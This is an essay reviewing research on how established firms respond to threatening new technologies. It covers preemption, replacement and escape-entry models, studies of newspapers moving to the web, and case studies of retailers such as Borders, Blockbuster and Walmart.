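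Shilong Sun and co-authors studied the spread of drive-in movie theaters across the United States between 1945 and 1957, according to Compass Lexecon's *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (2026). They found that preemptive entry was most likely in markets of intermediate size, where an early theater could credibly deter later ones. The likely reason is that a small town had no room for a second theater anyway, while one theater could not fill the market in a large city. The study shows that firms do preempt, but not that threatened incumbents do, because drive-ins were new businesses that did not threaten their owners' old ones. Igami's disk drive estimates are more direct evidence, since incumbents in that model would have lagged further behind if they had not wanted to preempt.

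Preemption also depends on the number of incumbents. The incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's model is a monopolist, so it captures the whole benefit of keeping a rival out. If ten similar firms share the market, a firm that blocked an entrant would bear the whole cost and collect about a tenth of the benefit. John Vickers showed in 1985 that when many incumbents compete and the new process is only slightly cheaper, a newcomer will outbid any of them for the patent. A town's only newspaper should therefore be more likely to preempt a rival than one of many travel agencies.

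### Uncertain inventions and tradable patents

Reinganum (1982), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, objected that research differs from an auction because the biggest spender may still fail. In Reinganum's model, spending raises a firm's success rate, h, and the firm makes the discovery by time t with probability 1 − e^(−ht). Until some firm succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning its old profit, and every extra dollar it spends on research makes it likely to replace that profit sooner.

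Success is therefore worth more to the incumbent the closer the rival is to succeeding. It is worth about 30 if the rival has little chance, as for Arrow's monopolist, and about 85 if the rival is about to succeed. Reinganum's result is clearest for a *drastic* invention, one so much better that the old technology can no longer compete. Then D is zero and N equals E, since either firm would have the market to itself. Even an incumbent certain to be displaced has no more at stake than the entrant, and one with any chance of keeping its old profit for a while has less, so it spends less.

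Gilbert cautions against extending this to every lesser invention. When the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent spends more than twice as much as the entrant. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, shows that the replacement effect disappears if anyone can join the race and the incumbent commits its budget first. Outsiders keep joining until they expect no profit, so the pace of research stays the same whatever the incumbent spends, and holding back would not prolong its old profit.

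A firm adopting an existing technology faces less uncertainty than an inventor, which should favor preemption. Gilbert reports German evidence that fits this, from two studies by Dirk Czarnitzki and Kornelius Kraft. They found that new entrants invested more in research than incumbents did, but that incumbents spent more on licensing technology from others. A license goes to the highest bidder and can exclude everyone else, so it resembles the auction in Gilbert and Newbery's model. An ordinary software subscription is just as certain to arrive, but an incumbent that buys one does not shut anyone else out.

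Stephen Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that their result depends on an unstated assumption that firms cannot trade patents. Suppose the entrant in the worked case obtains the patent. It is worth 60 to the entrant and 85 to the incumbent, so both would gain from a sale at, say, 70. An incumbent that expects such a sale need not race. Salant concluded that if firms can trade patents, the more efficient inventor always wins the race and preemptive patenting never occurs.

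If this objection is right, a threatened incumbent may buy the technology without having been quick to develop it. Blockbuster had the chance to buy Netflix when it was for sale. But a sale requires both sides to agree on what the technology is worth, and an incumbent that underrates the threat will offer too little. Competition authorities may also block a purchase whose main value is removing a rival.

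### Adopting in order to survive

An incumbent that expects entry it cannot prevent may still adopt the technology to survive alongside the entrant or beat it. Economists call this the *escape-entry effect*. It differs from preemption, in which the incumbent adopts to discourage entry.

The effect depends on how far the incumbent is from the *technology frontier*, the best practice anywhere in the world. Let q be the chance that an entrant with frontier technology arrives, and suppose for simplicity that whichever firm loses earns nothing. An incumbent near the frontier can match the entrant if it innovates, so it keeps 130. If it does not innovate, it keeps its 100 only when no entrant comes. Its gain from innovating is

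130 − 100(1 − q) = 30 + 100q

An incumbent far behind the frontier loses to the entrant even if it innovates, so the improvement is worth something only when no entrant comes, and its gain is

(1 − q)(130 − 100) = 30 − 30q

With no threat, innovating is worth 30 to each incumbent. When q is one half, it is worth 80 to the incumbent near the frontier and 15 to the one far behind.

Aghion, Blundell and colleagues tested this prediction on British manufacturing in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (2008, final version 2009). They followed 5,161 domestically owned establishments in 180 narrowly defined industries from 1987 to 1993. They measured entry as the share of an industry's employment in foreign firms that had opened a new British site that year and had not previously operated in that industry in Britain. They measured distance from the frontier by comparing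 each British industry's output per worker with that of its American counterpart. About a fifth of the observations were within 3.5 percent of the American level or ahead of it, and another fifth were at least 50 percent behind.

A simple comparison could mislead, because foreign firms choose where to enter. If they prefer industries whose British firms are about to stumble, entry will appear to cause the stumbling. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked for changes in entry that had little to do with how local firms were performing. They used the Thatcher government's privatizations, interventions by the British competition authority, and the European Union's Single Market Program, which lowered barriers between member states. These reforms affected different industries in different years, and on the whole they brought in more foreign firms. The central regression took the form

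growth = a + b × entry + c × distance + d × (entry × distance) + other factors

where growth is the later rise in an incumbent's productivity. The prediction is that b is positive and d negative, so that entry helps near the frontier and the benefit shrinks and eventually reverses with distance. The estimates had those signs whether the researchers used the British reforms, the European ones or both. Raising entry by half a percentage point, a typical variation in the data, changed incumbents' later annual growth in output per worker as follows.

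| Distance from the American level | Effect on annual growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Close (nearest tenth) | +2.0 |
| Median | +0.7 |
| Far (furthest tenth) | −0.6 |

Average growth in the sample was about 1 percent a year, so these effects are large. Because productivity can also rise when incumbents copy the newcomers or close their worst plants, Aghion and colleagues examined the American patents of 174 firms listed in London and found the same pattern. New British-owned entrants, which were small and rarely had frontier technology, had no effect on productivity growth or patenting.

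The study is good evidence that threats can speed innovation in some firms and slow it in others, but weaker evidence about how fast incumbents adopt the technology that threatens them. A British car maker threatened by a Japanese plant in England can respond by making better cars, without giving up its existing business. The replacement effect might have been stronger if responding had meant abandoning a profitable product.

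The strength of competition may matter too. In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared competition, measured by profit margins, with patenting in seventeen British industries between 1973 and 1994, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. In their explanation, firms that are level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, while firms that have fallen behind see little profit in catching up when competition is fierce. Patenting peaked near the median industry's level of competition, so about half the industries were past the peak.

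### How threatened incumbents behaved

Will Mitchell's 1989 study of medical imaging equipment tests the effect of a threat more directly. Mitchell asked whether and when established makers entered new fields of the industry, such as CT scanning, which builds an image from many X-rays. Incumbents were more likely to enter a field if it threatened their core products or if they already had assets that the new product could use, such as a sales force that knew hospitals. The study compared incumbents with one another, so it does not show that threatened incumbents were quicker than entrants.

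In CT scanning, an established firm entered after the pioneer and still overtook it. EMI, a British company with little presence in medical imaging, sold the first commercial scanner in 1972. General Electric, an established maker, passed it in 1977, and EMI left the business in 1979. *Why the Strong May Be Late* (Foss, 2007) discusses a working paper by the strategy scholar Richard Makadok, who argued that strong firms are better able to wait until they know whether customers want the product, while a weak firm must go early because it cannot recover from a late start. In a comment on Foss's post, Makadok added that Siemens researchers had studied CT scanning in 1967 and shelved it, citing a former head of General Electric's medical business. By 2007 General Electric and Siemens dominated the market.

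Waiting suited General Electric, but Mitchell and Singh (1993), in *Death of the Lethargic*, found that incumbents that never moved tended to do badly. They followed 371 established medical imaging firms from 1953 to 1989, as five new fields emerged. Firms that did not expand into these fields tended to struggle in their established businesses, even where customers still wanted the old products. Firms that expanded survived longer and won more market share. By some measures, though, a failed attempt to expand did more harm than staying put. Stronger firms are probably more likely both to expand and to survive, so the comparison overstates what expansion would have done for a weak firm. The harm from failed attempts also suggests that a threat is a poor reason to enter a field that a firm cannot master.

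Established stockbrokers faced a more direct conflict with their existing business in the late 1990s, when customers began trading online for lower commissions. *Competitor See, Competitor Do* (Debruyne and Reibstein, 2005) examined when they entered the online market. An incumbent was more likely to enter after firms of similar size and resources had done so. Market attractiveness and firm characteristics did not fully explain the timing.

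One explanation is that brokers learned from their peers that online trading was worthwhile. Another is that a peer's move online reduced the profit they could expect from not adopting. While every large broker charges high commissions, each can hope to keep its own. Once a similar firm offers cheap online trades, customers can leave for a company they already regard as equivalent, and the other brokers can no longer count on their old commissions. In the worked case, the profit from not adopting falls from 100 toward 45. Under either explanation, the pressure came at least partly from other incumbents. Established firms could therefore all ignore an entrant for years and then adopt within a short time of one another, even if none of them had become better managed.

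Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis (2000) traced 64 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. Outsiders introduced slightly more than incumbents over the whole period, but large firms and incumbents introduced the majority after the Second World War. This counts against the claim that incumbents rarely bring out radical products. The count may understate incumbents' record, since potential entrants usually far outnumber them. Chandy and Tellis did not measure how threatened each incumbent was, so their count cannot show that threats caused the postwar change. Large firms also acquired research laboratories in those decades, which would produce the same change.

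Studies of research spending suggest the opposite. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites work by Khanna, by Lerner, and by Czarnitzki and Kraft in which firms that were behind tried to catch up, and in which being the challenger raised a firm's incentive to innovate while being the defender lowered it. Gilbert's survey likewise finds that tests of preemption generally do not show incumbents investing in ways that keep competitors out, with licensing among the exceptions. The evidence for faster adoption is therefore stronger when the threatened firm can buy or copy the technology than when it must invent it.

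### The test of Chinese imports

China's rise as an exporter threatened thousands of manufacturers at about the same time, for reasons that had little to do with the manufacturers' own decisions. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the share of American spending on goods that went to Chinese goods rose from 0.6 percent in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007. No European or American firm could have kept Chinese producers out by adopting a new technology first, so researchers can use the rise in imports to test whether firms innovate to escape competition, but not whether they innovate to preempt it.

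In a 2016 paper, Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen studied firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. A rise of 10 percentage points in China's share of an industry's imports was associated with about 3.2 percent more patents and 3.6 percent more computers per worker. To separate the effect of imports from other changes, they used the removal of European quotas on particular products, mainly textiles and clothing, after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. They estimated that Chinese competition accounted for 14 percent of Europe's technology upgrading between 2000 and 2007. About half of that came from changes within firms. The rest came from workers moving to firms that were already more advanced, which raises the economy's overall level of technology but is not faster adoption by the threatened firm.

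In 2020, Autor, Dorn, Hanson, Gary Pisano and Pian Shu found the opposite for the United States. They matched three decades of American patents to the companies that owned them. Firms in industries more exposed to Chinese imports had lower sales and profits, spent less on research, and produced fewer patents. The fall in patents appeared once the researchers allowed for trends with other causes, especially in computers and chemicals. It was larger among firms that were initially less profitable.

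In 2021, Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau reanalyzed the patent data behind the European result and found that the positive effect did not hold up under other reasonable statistical methods. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen defended their conclusion. The dispute is mainly about patents. The figures for computer use come from separate data, so the evidence on adoption is largely unaffected, but the claim that Chinese competition made European firms more inventive is now less secure.

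If the patent findings for both regions are nonetheless right, distance from the frontier does not explain the difference in any simple way. American industries usually define the frontier, so the escape-entry effect should have been stronger in the United States than in Europe. But Chinese exporters in those years competed mostly on cost and did not bring frontier technology. In the theory behind the British study, entrants one step behind the frontier encourage innovation among firms at a middle distance, have little effect on firms close to it, and discourage the laggards. This would fit a rise in European patenting and no change in American patenting, but it would not explain an American fall. Aghion and colleagues found that imports into Britain had a positive average effect that shrank with distance from the frontier, a weaker version of the pattern they found for foreign plants.

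Lost profit is a better explanation of the fall. Firms pay for most research out of their own earnings, so a firm whose margins collapse may cut research even when it can see that innovating would help. The larger effect on less profitable American firms is consistent with this. A threat can therefore increase a firm's incentive to innovate while reducing the money it has to do so.

The two studies also measured different things. A clothing manufacturer that has lost its cheapest products to China may adopt design software and computerized stock control without inventing anything to patent. The American study has no figure for computers comparable to the other study's, so its results don't rule out that American firms cut their research while buying more of other people's technology.

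## The case that incumbents wait, then rush without changing how they work

The worked case has so far shown a threat at a single moment, but an old business usually shrinks over several years. Even if an incumbent was right to wait at first, waiting may later cost it more than adopting. Scholars who take the third view add that managers are frightened by then, which affects how they use the new technology.

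### When waiting stops paying

In the worked case, an incumbent that cannot keep the entrant out declines to pay 40 to raise its profit from 45 to 55. Suppose its customers then keep leaving until the old business brings in only 5, while the new technology would still bring in 55. Adopting would then raise profit by 50, which is more than the cost of 40.

| Profit if it does not adopt | Profit if it adopts | Gain | Gain after paying 40 |
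|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 10 | −30 |
| 35 | 55 | 20 | −20 |
| 25 | 55 | 30 | −10 |
| 15 | 55 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 55 | 50 | 10 |

The incumbent adopts only after losing more than two-thirds of its old profit. That takes four years if profit falls by 10 a year, and two if it halves every year. The incumbent can adopt at that point even if the new technology hasn't improved and its managers haven't learned anything.

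The table assumes that a late adopter earns as much as an early one. At the end of the decline, the incumbent needs more than 45 from the new technology to cover the cost of adopting it and replace the 5 it still earns from the old one. If starting late cut the new technology's earnings by a fifth, from 55 to 44, the incumbent would never adopt. The disk drive makers Igami studied seem to have been in this position after they missed their best opportunity.

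The cost of 40 may also fall as the old business shrinks. In *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (2008), Thomas Holmes, David Levine and James Schmitz pointed out that firms often have trouble fitting a new technology into their work and must cut output for a while. This *switchover cost*, the output and profit lost during the change, is larger for a firm that earns more on each sale.

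Suppose two firms each sell 1,000 units a year, one at a profit of $50 a unit and the other at $5. A new process would save each firm $2 a unit for a year, after which it will be obsolete. But the first 100 units made with it would cost an extra $30 each. The high-profit firm would still earn $20 on each of those units, so it would keep selling and earn $3,000 less than with the old process. The low-profit firm would lose money on each one, so it would stop selling for a while and give up $5 a unit, or $500. Each firm would save $1,800 on the other 900 units. The low-profit firm therefore gains $1,300 by adopting the process, and the high-profit firm loses $1,200.

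If the extra cost were only $3 a unit, both firms would lose $300 during the change, regardless of their profit per unit. The size of the disruption also matters in the economists' formal results. Clement (2008) explains in *Creative Disruption* that a large disruption reverses Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's finding that a threatened monopolist will outbid an entrant, but a small one does not.

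Boeing's 787 airliner is one of Clement's examples of a large disruption. Boeing asked its suppliers to deliver big sections of the plane already assembled, and they fell behind schedule. It then had them send the parts unassembled, which also went badly. Airlines had ordered 817 planes, worth more than $100 billion, and each delay postponed that income. Schmitz observed that Boeing could have sold the planes earlier if it had kept its old way of building them.

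Holmes, Levine and Schmitz compare firms with more and less market power, not one firm at two dates, but their reasoning also applies to a single incumbent whose profits are falling. Suppose the cost of 40 in the worked case is 25 for the technology and 15 in old profit lost during the change, which is a third of the 45 that the old business earns. When the old business earns only 5, the lost profit is less than 2 and the total cost is about 27. Because the cost falls with old profit, the incumbent would adopt once its old profit fell below 22.5, rather than below 15.

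As the gain from adopting rises and the cost falls, a project that managers had good reason to reject can become worthwhile within a year or two. This explains why the incumbent moves late but not why it rushes, since a firm that knew its own figures could plan the change in advance.

### Entrants that lengthen the wait

An entrant may benefit from the incumbent's delay, and can sometimes prolong it by choosing when to enter. In *Disruptive Timing*, Chu, Li and colleagues model this choice as a game in which the entrant decides when to enter with the new technology, and the incumbent then decides whether and when to switch. Each technology improves for everyone through general progress, and for each firm that uses it through experience. An incumbent that switches gives up its experience with the old technology and starts with none with the new one.

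The incumbent's best response depends on whether general progress in the new technology is faster than the total improvement the incumbent can make to the old one, including what it learns from experience. If it isn't, the incumbent either switches as soon as the entrant arrives or never does, because waiting only adds to the experience it would give up by switching. An entrant can then gain by arriving late, when the incumbent has too much experience with the old technology to switch.

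Chu and colleagues give the example of Akamai, which since 1998 has built a worldwide network of specialized machines for delivering websites quickly. Cloudflare offered the same service with software on ordinary machines, more than ten years after that approach had become well known. Nobody outside Cloudflare can say whether it waited on purpose. By 2025 Akamai still had not switched to software on ordinary machines.

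If the new technology does improve faster, it will eventually overtake the old one whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent may then wait and switch later, and an early entrant gains experience while the incumbent is still collecting its old profits. Both firms learn at the same rate after the switch, so the entrant's lead never closes. The incumbent's lasting share of the market is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(λD/β))

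where λ is how fast a firm improves the new technology through experience, D is the number of years between the entrant's arrival and the incumbent's switch, and β measures how much customers differ in their tastes. If λ/β is one half, an incumbent that switches at once keeps 50 percent of the market. After a delay of two years it keeps 27 percent, and after four years 12 percent.

This gives an incumbent a reason to hurry once it has decided to switch, because each further month of delay permanently lowers its share. An incumbent can be right to wait for years and then rush.

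Chu and colleagues suggest that Google's response to ChatGPT might be a case of sensible waiting. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017. They estimate that moving its search engine to generative AI as soon as OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 would have cost Google tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars in profit. They concede that it may take years or decades to tell a waiting incumbent from a failing one, so the idea is hard to test on any current case.

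Their model treats a firm as a single rational decision-maker, so it cannot explain why a company would pay for a new technology and then use it like the old one.

### Newspapers move to the web

Clark Gilbert, a Harvard Business School scholar (not the economist Richard Gilbert), found companies doing this in a 2005 study. He followed eight newspapers owned by four companies as they responded to the internet. He conducted 62 interviews, read internal documents and sat in on meetings.

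Newspapers opened websites early but were slow to fund online projects, and proposals commonly waited two years. Clark Gilbert argues in the journalism magazine Nieman Reports that established firms first reject the new business because it makes no sense by the measures on which good managers are usually judged. Christensen gives a similar explanation for why drive makers turned down small drives.

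Between about 1996 and 1998, managers came to see the web as a threat to the printed newspaper. The newspapers then increased their online spending by 200 to 400 percent. At the same time, headquarters took control of the online business. Staff stopped experimenting, and the websites became copies of the print edition. Seven of the eight newspapers fit this pattern.

Gilbert concluded that the sense of threat had opposite effects on two kinds of inertia. It reduced *resource rigidity*, the failure to move money, staff and attention to the new technology, but worsened *routine rigidity*, the failure to change how the work is done once the money has moved.

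Routine rigidity can make a late rush unprofitable. In the worked case, once the old business has fallen to 5, adopting is worthwhile only if the new technology brings in more than 45. A newspaper that paid 40 for a website and earned 30 from it, because the site carried only the previous day's articles, would end up 15 worse off than if it had done nothing.

The study covered only eight newspapers, all of which went through the same internet boom. Companies in many industries spent far more on the web in 1998 than in 1996, including some that felt no threat from it. Seven of the eight papers also behaved alike, which left little to compare them with. The study is better evidence that spending and routines can move in opposite directions than that fear caused those changes.

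In the autumn of 2000, Gilbert surveyed the 100 largest metropolitan newspapers in the United States as part of a project with Christensen. Of the managers who ran the papers' websites, 54 percent called the internet a powerful or extremely powerful threat to their organization. About half said that more than 75 percent of their online content came directly from the printed paper.

The copying extended to advertising. Half of the sites collected no information about readers' age, income or other characteristics, so they had to show every reader the same advertisements, as a printed paper does. The New York Times, which did collect this information, charged 70 percent more for advertisements aimed at particular readers. Mensing's finding that newspapers had barely changed their online business strategies by 2005 suggests that the problem lasted.

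Gilbert, like Christensen, recommended a separate unit for the new business. In the survey, newspapers that ran their websites separately from the print organization scored more than twice as high on a measure of innovation as those that didn't. The separate sites also had nearly four million more pages a month on which to sell advertising. Both comparisons control for the size of the local market, the number of online employees, the site's launch date and the number of local internet users.

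These results do not account for the quality of the managers. A publisher willing to give up control of the website may also have hired more inventive people to run it, and the paper might have done well under any structure. A separate unit also didn't help much by itself. Where managers of separate sites still considered the effect on print, the sites were less innovative and reached fewer people.

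Gilbert therefore recommended that companies frame a new business differently when funding it and when running it. Senior managers can describe the web as a threat when they ask for a budget, since a business presented only as an opportunity tends to get too little money. The people who then run the site should treat it as a new business with its own customers.

Newspaper managers in 2000 probably feared cannibalization more than they needed to. About four in ten readers of newspaper websites also read the printed paper, and two in ten subscribed to it. Gilbert also asked the papers in the field study to name their 25 largest print advertisers and their 25 largest online ones, and found seven matches out of a possible 200. This suggests that a paper's own site was taking few of its print advertisers. But newspapers could still lose advertisers to other companies' sites, as they later did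 to Craigslist, and online sales to new customers may not make up for those losses.

### Why a threat can narrow what managers do

Routine rigidity builds on an older idea, *threat rigidity*, which Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton set out in 1981. They argued that people and organizations under threat tend to consider less information, concentrate decisions at the top, and fall back on what they already do well. This can be useful when the threat is familiar, because the practiced response is probably right, but it does harm when the threat is new.

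Newspapers knew how to respond to a rival newspaper, for example by hiring more reporters, cutting the price or improving the sports section. They had no practiced response to a website that ran classified advertisements for free. Iron ore producers were in an easier position. Schmitz and José Galdon-Sanchez found that these producers changed their work rules when competition increased, and that productivity then surged. Clement also cites a study in which American cement makers did the same under pressure from foreign producers. Both cases count against any claim that a threat always hardens routines. But the rivals in these industries sold the same product by similar methods, so managers could see which rules to change.

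Another theory suggests that threats should make managers bolder. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed *prospect theory*, according to which people tend to avoid risks when they expect gains and take them when they expect losses. Most people would take a certain $50 over an even chance of $100, but would risk an even chance of losing $100 to avoid a certain loss of $50. A manager who expects the old business to decline should therefore be more willing to bet on a new one. Gilbert's distinction could reconcile the two theories if managers take risks with the budget but become cautious about everything else.

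*How the Past and the Present Shape Decisions for the Future* (Zürn, Buder and Unfried, 2023) tested which theory describes managers better. The participants were 400 top managers of large American companies, 400 people with some management experience, and 400 members of the general public. Each participant read about a company and decided whether it should innovate. In the opportunity version, innovating could earn a large payoff or nothing, while declining earned a certain medium payoff. In the threat version, the same amounts were losses. Participants' own payments also depended on the result.

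The less experienced participants innovated more often under threat, as prospect theory predicts. The top managers innovated much less often. They were also more reluctant when the company's previous innovation had failed.

A second set of experiments gave a different result for ordinary people. Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024), in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, gave two groups of 150 Americans six short business stories, each with a threat version and an opportunity version.

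| Share who chose to innovate | Opportunity | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 72% | 65% |
| Second experiment | 77% | 58% |

The stories may explain the difference. In the earlier experiments, not innovating had a certain result, so innovating was clearly the gamble. In the stories, the company's future was uncertain either way. Fewer participants saw innovating as the more uncertain choice under threat (66 percent) than when there was an opportunity (74 percent). If not innovating also looks like a gamble, a taste for risk no longer favors innovation. Real managers are usually in this situation, since they don't know exactly how much they will lose by waiting.

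Zürn and colleagues also suspected that managers hold back because they would regret a failed innovation more than a failure to act. Participants in the second experiment of 2024 did expect more regret under threat. But accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of the threat by only about 3 percent, so regret explains very little of the reluctance.

The experiment with top managers challenges Gilbert's account because the threatened managers chose to innovate less, while his publishers spent more once they felt threatened. But each participant in the experiment made one choice in a few minutes about an invented company, whereas the publishers had already turned down online projects for about two years and increased their spending while the web was visibly growing. The experiments also stopped at the decision to innovate, so they cannot show whether threatened managers then copy the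 old way of working.

### The replication in bookselling and telecoms

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021) test Gilbert's theory more closely in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*. They set out to repeat Gilbert's study with many years of records on book retailing and telecommunications companies, but revised the theory when some companies did not behave as it predicted.

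Gilbert had placed managers on a single scale from opportunity to threat. König and colleagues separated this into whether managers expect a gain or a loss and how much control they think they have. The two often go together, since people tend to feel less in control when they face a loss, but a publisher might expect heavy losses and still be confident of limiting them. The table compares their conclusions with Gilbert's and also draws on ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a business school summary covering the German book retailers and European mobile telecom companies in the study.

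| | Gilbert (2005) | König and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| What frees money for the new technology | A sense of threat, which is both necessary and sufficient | An expected loss with a medium sense of control, or an expected gain with a strong one |
| What hardens routines | The same sense of threat that frees the money | An expected loss with little sense of control, partly because money stays short |
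| Why a separate unit helps | Its managers can see an opportunity | It develops its own identity, which gives its staff a sense of gain and control |

Managers who expected to gain from the new technology would pay for it only if they also thought it was especially relevant to their company. This may be why so many early proposals for newspaper websites were delayed. A publisher in 1995 could see the web as an opportunity without thinking it mattered much.

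The finding about control makes sense at the low end, because managers who believe that nothing they do will help have little reason to spend, like the incumbent in the worked case that cannot keep the entrant out. At the high end, managers who expect a loss but feel sure they can handle it probably see no urgency. The economic models do not predict the high-end result, because in them a better chance of keeping the entrant out always makes adoption more attractive.

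A difference in control may also help reconcile Gilbert's publishers with the top managers in the experiment. A large newspaper in 1997 had money, readers and a local reputation, so its executives could reasonably feel some control over what happened online. The managers in the experiment faced odds they could not change. But the experiment did not vary how much control participants had, so this is a guess.

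The Italian publisher GEDI is a good example of a company investing where it expects to gain. *Unpacking the Disruption Process* (Cozzolino, Verona and Rothaermel, 2018) traces its response to the internet from 1995 to 2017. GEDI owns the national daily La Repubblica, and at the time it also had 13 local papers. When the web first arrived, the company treated it as an opportunity and tried out new projects by itself. It became defensive later, when competitors such as Google and Facebook grew strong, and used alliances and acquisitions to speed up the change.

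Even in this defensive phase, GEDI did more than copy its newspapers onto a screen. It took in more material from outside, and in 2011 one of its local papers used a crowdsourcing tool to collect reports from readers. GEDI made a profit of €11.9 million in 2016, while a rival publisher, Gruppo24Ore, lost €92.6 million. Cozzolino and colleagues credit senior managers who supported experiments. They chose GEDI because it was an unusually fast adopter, so it is poor evidence of what most threatened incumbents do.

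Gilbert's distinction between the two rigidities holds up well in the replication. A company can pay for a new technology and still use it in the old way. But the replication contradicts his claim that a threat always frees money, because a threat that makes managers feel helpless can leave the company short of both money and new ways of working. Other threats can free money, and so can an attractive opportunity.

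Gilbert's claim that the same fear leads a company to spend more and makes its routines more rigid is now doubtful as a general rule. König and colleagues found that a lack of money can also make routines more rigid, perhaps because a company that cannot hire new people or buy new systems must carry on with those it has. If so, a late incumbent can fail either by spending heavily on copying its old product, as most of the newspapers Gilbert studied did, or by spending too little to do anything else.

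The argument for a separate unit has held up better, since studies by Gilbert and by König and colleagues found that it helped in different industries. But timing is still difficult. In the worked case, the unit would pay for itself only after most of the old profit had gone, when the parent company would have little left to fund it.

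## Retailers and travel agencies: could adoption have saved them?

The three views disagree about what a retailer could have gained by moving online early. If incumbents are slow because of the replacement effect, an earlier start would have brought little extra profit. If the threat makes moving first worthwhile, an early start should have kept some rivals out. If managers usually wait and then rush, even a late start could have worked, provided the company also changed how it worked.

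No bookseller or toy shop could have kept Amazon out of online retailing, so preemption was not a realistic option. Adoption could still save a company but not restore its old profits, so one that owed most of those profits to lenders might fail even if it adopted on time.

### Five retailers and the web

| Retailer | First sold or rented online | What it did next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 1996 | Bought the online retailer Jet.com for $3.3 billion in 2016 | Online sales of about $120 billion in the year to January 2025 |
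| Barnes & Noble | 1997 | Launched an e-reader in 2009 | Survived with fewer shops; sold to an investment firm in 2019 |
| Borders | 1998 | Had Amazon run its site from 2001 to 2008 | Liquidated in 2011 |
| Toys "R" Us | 1998 | Had Amazon run its site from 2000 to 2006 | Closed its American shops in 2018 |
| Blockbuster | 2004 | Linked its online service to its shops in 2006 | Bankrupt in 2010 |

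Four of the five were selling online within about three years of Amazon's opening in July 1995. The survivors were only a year or two ahead of Borders and Toys "R" Us, which is too little to explain such different results. The companies differed much more in what they did after opening their websites.

Borders, then the second-largest American bookstore chain, handed its website to Amazon in 2001. The site had lost about $18 million in 2000 on sales of about $27 million, while Amazon's sales that year were $2.8 billion. Amazon took the orders, held the stock and shipped the books, and Borders received a share of the sales. The decision was reasonable on the figures Borders had, and close to the one implied by Arrow's argument for a business that costs more than it adds. But Borders then learned almost nothing about selling online for seven years. When it opened its own site again in 2008,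 it had to compete with Amazon for customers Amazon had been serving, and it had made its last annual profit in 2006.

Toys "R" Us took more online orders for Christmas 1999 than it could deliver on time. In 2000 it gave up its own site and signed a ten-year agreement with Amazon. Toys "R" Us chose and bought the toys, Amazon ran the site and the warehouses, and Toys "R" Us paid Amazon $50 million a year plus a percentage of sales to be its exclusive toy seller. Amazon later let other merchants sell toys too. Toys "R" Us sued in 2004, and a New Jersey judge released it from the agreement in 2006.

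By then Toys "R" Us was also heavily in debt. Investors had bought the company for $6.6 billion in 2005, mostly with borrowed money that the company itself had to repay. In the year to January 2017 it earned about $460 million before interest and paid nearly all of it to its lenders. That year it announced that it would spend $100 million over three years on its online business, which was less than a quarter of one year's interest. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2017. An earlier start online would have helped, but a chain with ordinary debts could probably have survived, at least for longer, with the same poor website.

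Blockbuster is the strongest evidence that a late start can work. John Antioco, its chief executive until 2007, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011 that launching the online service and dropping late fees each cost about $200 million. In November 2006 the company began letting online subscribers return DVDs at a shop and take home another film free, which Netflix could not match. Blockbuster passed three million online subscribers in 2007, and that spring Netflix lost subscribers for the first time. Unlike the newspapers Clark Gilbert studied, Blockbuster had used its old assets in a new way.

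But the online service lost money, and Blockbuster had borrowed heavily in 2004 to pay its shareholders a special dividend of about $900 million. Antioco left in 2007 after a dispute with the investor Carl Icahn. His successor raised the price of the online service, cut its marketing and focused on the shops again. Netflix started streaming films the same year. Even if Blockbuster had beaten Netflix at renting DVDs by post, it would soon have needed to change again, as Netflix did, so the online service might not have saved it for more than a few years.

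Walmart started selling online first but did not spend heavily on it until late. It made its website a separate company with outside investors in 2000 and bought them out in 2001. In the year to January 2016, online sales were still only about 3 percent of its total. When Walmart warned in October 2015 that spending on wages and online retail would reduce its profit, its shares fell 10 percent in a day. It then bought Jet.com and put that company's founder in charge of its American online business. Walmart said in May 2025 that its online business had made a quarterly profit for the first time, both in the United States and worldwide, almost 29 years after the site opened.

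The company also changed how its shops worked. Staff began picking grocery orders from the shelves for customers to collect by car, and the shops became warehouses for local delivery. Walmart says that about 90 percent of Americans live within ten miles of one of its shops. This resembles the late rush that the third view describes, except that Walmart changed its routines as well as its budget.

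Walmart had other advantages that make it a poor test of what adoption can do. More than half of its American sales are groceries, which are expensive to ship, and most people still bought them in shops in 2015. Its shops therefore kept earning money while the website lost it. Books, films and toys are much easier to ship, and books and films can be sold as files. Borders could have made the same decisions as Walmart and still run out of money years before its online business became profitable.

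Barnes & Noble is a fairer comparison for Borders because it sold the same things. It built a website, brought in the German publisher Bertelsmann as a partner for $200 million, and later developed the Nook e-reader, whose division lost $475 million in the year to April 2013. The investment firm Elliott bought the whole chain for about $683 million in 2019, including its debt. Under a new chief executive, Barnes & Noble let local managers choose their own books and started opening shops again. It survived, but its online spending never made it a serious rival to Amazon. Its recovery came mostly from better bookshops and the closure of Borders.

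### Checking the anecdotes

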